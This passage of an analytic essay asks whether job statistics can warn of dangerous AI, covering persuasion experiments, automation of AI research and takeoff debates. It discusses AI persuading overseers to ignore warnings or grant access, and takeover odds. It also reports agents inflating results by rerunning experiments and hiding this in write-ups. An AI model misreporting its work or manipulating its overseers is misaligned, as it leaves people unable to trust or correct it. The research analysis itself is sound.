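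OpenAI's delegation records are the closest existing example. The success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but perhaps partly because researchers learned what to delegate. The average also hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Watching a training run can take all night but involve very few decisions, so an observer should choose markers by how many decisions depend on earlier ones, as well as by how long the work lasts.

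The record also has to include how much supervision the AI had. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company's systems could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, but "under human direction". Less supervision is evidence about the AI's abilities only if the quality of the finished work does not fall, since a company may simply be checking less, as the software firm with overloaded reviewers did.

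## Checking the signal for persuasion

Researchers can test persuasion more directly than long unsupervised work, by having AI talk to people and measuring whether those people change their minds. Recent experiments have found that AI is more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Employment in sales and public relations is much weaker evidence of AI's persuasiveness, because employers can cut those jobs for other reasons or keep them after AI becomes persuasive.

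### What persuasion would have to do

Someone could use AI to shift the opinions of millions of voters, which would take only a small effect on each. An AI escaping its developers' control might instead have to persuade one engineer to ignore a warning or grant it access to a system. That would take a large effect on a person whose job is to be suspicious, though it might only have to work once. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI with misaligned goals could sway the people who audit it.

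Where AI developers' safety frameworks address persuasion, they mostly cover manipulation of the public. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. Google calls this level exploratory and lists it under misuse. It argues against very costly security for such models because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

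OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or vast economic losses. The risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided persuasion did not meet these criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

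Fortune (2025) found experts divided over the change. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release. Both had a point, as Hackenburg and colleagues later showed that AI was very persuasive, but their experiments took seven months and thousands of participants. Google does test for manipulation with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) measures whether the AI succeeds (efficacy) and how often it tries (propensity).

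Persuasion reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework calls it "harmful manipulation", the only one of its four categories of systemic risk without defined tiers. OpenAI prefers to monitor for it after release instead of testing beforehand. That makes sense for a campaign aimed at the public, since the messages have to reach people and can be looked for. Monitoring after release offers little protection if an AI persuades the company's own staff before then. The Preparedness Framework partly covers this case under "undermining safeguards" and "long-range autonomy", but only as subjects for research. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026 after a model came close to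 a critical level of hacking ability.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

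The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

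| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI only tied with the coached debaters when it was held to roughly human length and speed. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

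This suggests that people who oversee AI could partly protect themselves by limiting how much it writes to them and taking time to check its claims. Even then, based on these results, it might argue as well as a coached debating champion.

The same researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but AI's lead is clear. However, the canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or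 facial expressions, and giving away part of a small bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment.

Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

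In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the seven AI models it tested were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these participants had agreed to sit through a persuasive conversation. To find out what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built one and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups for the next eight weeks:

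- one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation;
- another group used an unmodified chatbot;
- the last group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion would have moved a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation would have moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, covert persuasion did have a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

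One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received it, covert persuasion had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

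Timing may also have raised the open conversation's measured effect, since participants answered the questions straight after it. Among people whose last opportunity to encounter a covert argument came within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was nearly three times the average. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this as cause and effect, because these people may have differed in other ways.

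Users also partly noticed. They rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right, but it is less reassuring about loss of control. An AI agent's overseers are paid to read its reports, which regularly cover the very subjects it might want to mislead them about. But they can also consult colleagues and check the facts, and they know that the AI might be wrong or deceptive. Neither experiment tested whether AI can persuade such a person to break a safety rule.

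### Jobs that depend on persuasion

Predicted orders place telemarketers near the front more clearly than any other persuasive occupation. As predicted, telemarketers' employment fell by 51% between 2019 and 2024. Levanon estimates that it fell by around 14% a year in 2023–25, after adjusting for changes in industries, but does not rely on that figure because the data are thin.

This success is weak evidence about persuasive AI. Frey and Osborne expected telemarketing to be automated early even though they thought machines were bad at persuasion. The timing also doesn't fit well with persuasive AI as the cause. If telemarketing employment fell by 14% in 2024, it must already have fallen by about 43% between 2019 and 2023, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of 2022. Call blocking and cheaper online advertising are more likely causes of the earlier losses.

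Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives are a much larger group, with about 1.6 million workers. Their numbers are falling by a modest percentage each year, but Levanon counts this among the largest absolute losses in the data and attributes it to business customers now buying through online portals and marketplaces. If so, customers compare prices on a screen without a sales conversation, and nothing has taken over the representative's persuasion. Levanon describes a similar change in audiovisual equipment repair, which declined because of streaming and disposable electronics, not because repairs were automated.

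The number of public relations specialists had stopped growing by 2023–25 but had not started to decline. Even a decline would be an ambiguous sign of AI's ability to persuade, because much of their work is writing. An employer could cut staff because AI drafts press releases quickly, whether or not the releases persuade anyone. Exposure scores have the same problem. The Eloundou scores measure time saved, so a high score for writing a fundraising letter wouldn't mean that the letter brought in more money.

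Canvassers and fundraisers are better markers in principle, since their work succeeds only if someone agrees to something or gives money. But volunteers do some of this work, and they don't appear in employment statistics. OpenAI also prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning, so canvassers could keep their jobs even if its models could do the work better. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some campaigns reportedly do use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but this wouldn't displace anyone if no canvasser would have visited those voters.

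### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can out-persuade experts. Online purchasing is already reducing the number of sales representatives, so a further fall next year is likely whether or not AI has this ability. The table compares what the observer would learn from employment and from an experiment, using invented probabilities:

| Evidence | Probability if AI has the ability | Probability if it doesn't | Observer's new estimate |
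|---|---|---|---|
| Sales jobs fall | 0.6 | 0.5 | 34% |
| Sales jobs hold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 26% |
| AI beats experts in a randomized experiment | 0.9 | 0.05 | 89% |

Neither employment result should change the observer's mind much.

A false alarm, in which sales jobs disappear for reasons other than persuasive AI, is the easier error to guard against. Some sales representatives mostly take repeat orders, while others win over reluctant customers. If online purchasing is the cause, the order-takers should lose their jobs first. Persuasive AI would also threaten the representatives who win customers over, and customers would still have sales conversations, but with a machine. Occupational statistics don't separate the two kinds of work, but a company's own sales records might.

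The opposite error is more dangerous, and an observer could be making it now. AI already outperformed champion debaters in experiments that began in October 2025. Levanon's employment figures mostly cover earlier years, so they could hardly reflect this.

Later figures on sales jobs may not reflect AI's skill at persuasion either. AI's advantage depended on people reading long messages for a quarter of an hour, which few customers will do for a company trying to sell them something. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts, and good sales representatives often have customers who know and trust them. Companies might also keep AI on a tight script because they could be liable for false claims. Sales jobs could therefore hold up for years after AI becomes able to out-argue the people who oversee it.

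### What job records could add to experiments

Compared with a direct experiment, employment in these occupations is very weak evidence of whether AI can persuade people. Random assignment rules out online purchasing, interest rates and the other factors that affect employment, and researchers can repeat the experiment with each new model.

Experiments provide weaker evidence about persuasion when the stakes are high and about whether people will engage at all. Businesses could help fill that gap by reporting results instead of headcounts. A fundraising firm could randomly assign potential donors to an AI or a human fundraiser, then report how much each group gave and whether the donors were still giving six months later. It should count everyone it contacted, including those who ignored the message. Otherwise it would measure persuasion only where a persuasive conversation takes place, a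 problem that Velez and colleagues identified.

Even a very successful AI fundraiser would be only indirect evidence about loss of control, because donors have no duty to refuse. Automation of some security testing would be a closer marker. Companies hire testers to call or message employees and try to trick them into giving up passwords. The employees have been told to refuse, and it's easy to count how many give in. If AI succeeded as often as the best human testers, this would be strong evidence that it could talk its way past human safeguards, although some of these tricks rely more on impersonation than on argument. The occupation is too specialized for its employment figures to be much use, so the companies that run these tests would have to publish the results.

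## Checking the signal for research

Broad job losses could be a warning that AI was about to automate AI research only if they came first. People who study AI disagree about the order. Some expect AI to replace much of the ordinary workforce before it can do a whole research job. Others expect AI companies to automate their own research while most people still have their jobs.

### The argument that research comes late

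Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for the first view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Their main premise is that reasoning is only part of a researcher's job. They reviewed 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists and judged that AI could do six of them by reasoning alone, such as teaching and writing grant applications. The other eight included preparing tissue samples, operating electron microscopes and directing studies. They then used GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as requiring physical presence or complex use of a computer.

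An AI that could do a whole research job would therefore need to run long projects, coordinate with a team, operate ordinary software and handle equipment. Such an AI could do most other jobs too, and Erdil and Barnett expect AI to have automated many of them before then.

Some of their labels are debatable. For example, they count planning a study as more than reasoning, but conferring with health officials as reasoning alone. They also stress that reasoning covers only one of the five most important tasks. But weighting all 14 tasks by importance lowers reasoning's share only from 43% to 40%.

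The second premise is that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary office work than by automating research, and Erdil and Barnett conclude that they will mostly do that. They estimate that research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labor productivity since 1988, and that the country spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Much of the benefit of research also goes to people other than the company that paid for it.

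The third premise is that automating AI research alone wouldn't speed up AI dramatically, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million automated researchers with no more chips than before would soon be waiting for their experiments to run.

If they are right, the public would notice the warning, because several waves of job losses would come before AI transformed science.

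### Why AI research could be an exception

The first premise is much stronger for medicine than for AI research, the kind of research that matters most for loss of control. Apart from building and repairing data centers, AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, with no lab work such as preparing tissue samples. They still have to manage long projects and work with other people, so part of the premise still applies.

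The economic premise fits AI companies badly. Competitors and patients may get much of the benefit of a drug company's research, but an AI company that speeds up its own research gets a better model to sell and a faster start on the next one. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and automates other work only to raise or earn money. The essay uses this to explain why nearly all the competent agents of 2025 were coding agents.

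That is a guess about motives, but spending at OpenAI is consistent with it. Udinmwen reports that researchers there spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would come to nearly $6 million over 250 working days. Hardly any employer would pay that to automate a bookkeeper, so AI could take over research while it was still far too expensive for most jobs.

AI research also needs no license, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computer time. An AI surgeon would have to succeed almost every time, but an AI researcher could be very useful even if nine out of ten of its ideas failed, provided that someone could tell which one had worked.

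AI researchers themselves didn't expect their job to go early, since they placed it last of the four occupations in their surveys.

### The research AI can already do

Programming was the first part of AI research to be automated. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and who expected the next advances to be in coding. By May 2026, Import AI (2026) reported that the vast majority of people its author met at leading AI companies wrote code entirely through AI.

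Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The overstatement could be large, since the GitHub developers who wrote 17 times as much code released only 30% more software.

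A better measure is how much of the whole research process AI carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track this, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own result. At OpenAI, people still decide which ideas and results to pursue, but the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

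AI has gone further in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology (GeekRadar, 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

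Erdil and Barnett classified proving theorems as pure reasoning, so they would have expected AI to be good at it. But they also rejected the idea that AI would greatly accelerate research before it took over common jobs such as retail work and selling real estate. AI has now greatly accelerated research in mathematics without first taking over those jobs.

AI has also done well at some AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

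Both fields had a reliable way to tell whether AI had succeeded. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In July, AI helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but would have been very hard to find by brute force. The safety researchers had chosen failures they could measure, so an agent could try a method and see whether the measurements improved.

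### Where research agents still fail

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a new way to train models. They chose a recent method called SDPO, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen SDPO to solve the same problem. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, implement them, run experiments and decide when to stop.

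GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

The models also misreported their results. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and the records of their reasoning show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. A company that used these agents would have to check all their work, which would cancel much of the benefit.

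Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still couldn't match the method's performance. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and abandoned it after several bad results. This suggests that agents have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

The test is harsh because SDPO worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably don't get that far. An average researcher with the same budget might also have scored close to zero. The test also covers only one problem, and a different one could have produced a very different score.

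Agents also failed at more open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they include only narrow tasks that are easy to verify.

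Judging other people's ideas is hard for AI too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two newer models scored near chance while another scored below it.

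AI does better on everyday research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. In an earlier attempt, AI failed every task that one staff member tried to hand over.

These successes and failures fit codifiability. AI does research well when something other than its own judgment can confirm success, and badly when it has to judge for itself whether an idea is good. Neither side predicted quite this order. Erdil and Barnett seem right that AI needs much more than reasoning to do a whole research job, but AI has still automated large parts of AI research and mathematics before shop work, so observers can't rely on broad job losses to come first.

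### A list of tasks for AI research

Occupational categories are much too coarse to track the automation of AI research. The closest O*NET occupation to a researcher at a leading AI company is "computer and information research scientist". The first task on its list is working out hardware and software solutions to problems, which describes almost everything an AI company does.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks, which Epoch's staff based on earlier research and brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, consists of watching over training runs, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping models available to users. The staff split a task whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times. They also separated tasks that depend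 on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a promising method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasionally helps, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
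| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Here is how the ratings might change over a year, for five tasks with invented figures:

| Task | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Write code for experiments | 3 | 5 |
| Watch over training runs | 2 | 5 |
| Analyze results | 2 | 4 |
| Decide which experiment to run next | 1 | 1 |
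| Decide whether to scale up a method | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.8** | **3.2** |

The average rises a lot, but AI is no better at deciding what to work on. Research could still go much faster. If the first three tasks took up 60% of researchers' time and AI made them instant, people would have 2.5 times as much time for those decisions (1 ÷ 0.4). Research could then go up to 2.5 times as fast, if there were enough computing power for the extra experiments. An observer should therefore track both the average, which is a rough guide to how much AI is speeding up research, and the lowest ratings, which show whether AI could do research without people.

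Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective. Nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before its progress became self-reinforcing, and some tasks on the list may not matter. AI agents might not need to write memos for one another, for example. They might also make progress in ways unlike anything human researchers do now, and a list based on human work would then miss what mattered most. Still, if several AI companies rated the same list every few months, an observer would learn far more from the ratings than from the number of researchers the companies employ.

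### What scientists' jobs reveal

Employment data do little to settle the dispute. In Levanon's figures, the number of life scientists grew about 4 percentage points a year faster than the average job in 2023–25, and engineers also did well. This fits Erdil and Barnett's prediction that research jobs will last. It also fits the opposing view, because people who expect early automation mostly have in mind AI researchers, who are far too few to affect the total for scientists. The figures also end before most of AI's research successes in 2026.

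Later figures could be just as uninformative. As long as AI can do the coding but not the judging, a person with good judgment becomes more valuable, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model of jobs with one essential task left for people. So AI companies might keep hiring researchers until shortly before they no longer need any.

Records of AI use could reveal a change earlier, while the number of scientists is still growing. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions by scientific field and research task. Such records could show, for example, scientists moving from asking for help with code to handing over the choice of experiments.

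### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

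Both numbers are uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well the conclusion follows from it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump.

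In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic's August report that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Employment statistics showed no sign of this.

The finding bears on Erdil and Barnett's third premise. They expected AI to improve mainly because of more computing power, but METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. They could still be right that a shortage of chips will stop it later. Demirer and colleagues' formula for software bottlenecks gives a rough limit if research effort replaces code and computing power replaces human effort. As a comparison for σ, the elasticity of substitution, Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital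 in US manufacturing. With that value and an invented θ of 0.5, meaning that 1% more research effort speeds up progress by 0.5%, unlimited research effort on a fixed number of chips would speed up progress about fivefold. If θ were 0.7, the limit would be nearly 17-fold. A doubling is well below either limit, so it doesn't show where the limit is. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. They recommend experiments to improve them.

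### The AI Futures Project's forecast

METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known *AI 2027* scenario, to bring its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. Roughly, this means AI researchers good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in the forecasters' expectations, and even the one who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

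Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This follows if the overall acceleration is twofold and AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.3 if the overall acceleration is 1.4-fold, and 1.1 to 2.3 over METR's full range. The lower values would be much less surprising. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

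The forecasters tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run their full model, keeping only cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each gain in AI's general ability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's records of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
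| Extend the speed-up that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods depend on the same few measurements from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, the first date would move later, and the second probably would too. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and say their modeling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

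The forecast implies nearly the reverse of Erdil and Barnett's order. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would include all white-collar work. Many of those jobs would therefore become automatable within months of when AI research does, and few would have disappeared beforehand.

Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, is the weakest part of the case. In the typical run of the model that gives the February date, AI's taste matched that of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the findings that AI models do little better than chance at picking the stronger of two safety proposals and that agents couldn't invent a useful training method. AI models might choose experiments better inside an AI company, where they can see thousands of earlier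 results, but evidence on this isn't public.

Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat their test. If a model matched a human method it had never seen, and reported its results honestly, that would support the forecast much more strongly than another rise in the amount of code AI writes.

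## How much warning the signal gives

By the time official statistics recorded a fall in jobs, the AI behind it would probably be more than two years old. The signal would therefore give warning only if the danger took longer than that to arrive. People who study AI have argued since at least 2018 about whether its economic effects will come before or after the danger.

### The argument that danger comes first

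In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is a poor guide to how close AI is to becoming dangerous. Kokotajlo cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI could cause both that and faster growth, but the two may need different abilities and may follow those abilities after different delays. The same reasoning applies to jobs:

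lead time = (date of the dangerous ability + delay before harm) − (date of the job-automating ability + delay before the signal appears)

Nothing guarantees that the result is positive. Kokotajlo lists several ways it could be negative:

- An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a single copy could steer a political faction.
- Speeding up the whole economy means designing products and building factories, which may take longer than a political or military takeover.
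- An AI might only have to persuade the people in charge to keep ignoring those who warn about it.
- Rival powers might keep their best AI for themselves, so little of it would reach the market.

European expansion is a partial precedent for power shifting before economic growth speeds up. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, which is loose because nobody in 1700 was using growth figures to detect conquest.

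The argument is stronger against using total output as a warning signal than against using single occupations. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, points out that computers replacing typists didn't show up in GDP, and asks which measure would have captured it. A count of employed typists would have. But occupational data solve only one of the problems Kokotajlo raises, because an AI that is too expensive or too secret to speed up growth won't replace typists either.

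### The argument that economic effects come first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took the opposite view. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, and the earlier AI will already transform the economy. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so the change would be obvious.

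How much notice this would give depends on how fast AI's output grows. A reply to the essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace people perfectly and that its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, total output grows like this:

| Year | AI output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% |
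| 5 | 300 | 100% |

Output roughly doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, much as Christiano predicted. Growth would be plainly abnormal by the second year, three years before the table ends. But if AI's output grew tenfold each year, growth could go from 1% to 11% to 100%, with only one abnormal year before the year in which output doubled.

When Kokotajlo later asked for rough odds on some of these scenarios, Christiano gave about 25% to growth exploding without a four-year doubling first, and about 5% to companies or governments hoarding the technology so tightly that it didn't speed up growth. Christiano also objected that a "point of no return" is hard to define, because it depends on who is supposed to be able to turn back, and with enough political will people could reverse course quite late.

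Christiano now thinks the danger could be very close. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. The main short-term worry, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that AI companies are increasingly automating AI development.

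These odds are hard to reconcile with years of visible growth beforehand. If world output grew by 3% a year for three years, it would have to grow by 83% in the fourth to double over the four years. Superintelligence in 2027 would mean either that growth jumped with almost no earlier acceleration or that the danger came before the growth. Economic data would give little warning in either case.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI can improve itself rapidly without more chips or data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who had argued that broad automation would come before automated research, gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo thinks it's more likely than not. Even on Erdil's odds, anyone relying on job losses alone would run a sizeable risk of getting no warning.

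### Whether gradual progress leaves time

Mertens and colleagues at MIT are more hopeful. In their study of written work, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% in spring 2024 to 70% by summer 2025. If that pace continues, AI will succeed at 88–97% of written tasks by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They conclude that broad improvement over several years is predictable and gives policymakers time to adapt.

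The warning described in the study is time to adapt to upheaval in the labor market, and the argument is reasonable for that purpose. It applies less to loss of control. The study's models predate most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, and they were tested only on written answers. Gradual progress would also make the order of automation harder to see. If AI gets better at nearly all written work at once, few occupations will stand out as the first to be automated.

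*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes another possible source of time to respond. Once AI had largely automated AI research, the resulting systems might soon affect the whole economy if they could learn new kinds of work from little data or practice in simulation. If they needed a lot of data and trial and error in each field, there would be a lag that governments could use. But most jobs would stay the same during that lag, so governments would need some other way to know it had begun.

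### How long the signal takes to appear

Suppose an AI company develops a model in December 2026 that could do most of the work in some occupation. The table estimates when an outside observer would find out from employment data.

| Event | Delay after the previous event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The model gains the ability inside the company | – | December 2026 |
| The company releases it | 3 months | March 2027 |
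| Employers use it widely | 10 months | January 2028 |
| Employment starts to fall | 3 months | April 2028 |
| Monthly payroll data show the fall | 2 months | June 2028 |
| The official occupational survey shows it | 12 months after the fall starts | April 2029 |

The length of the first delay is a guess, because companies rarely publish it, and it can easily grow. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, after internal safety tests, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its successor came out in November.

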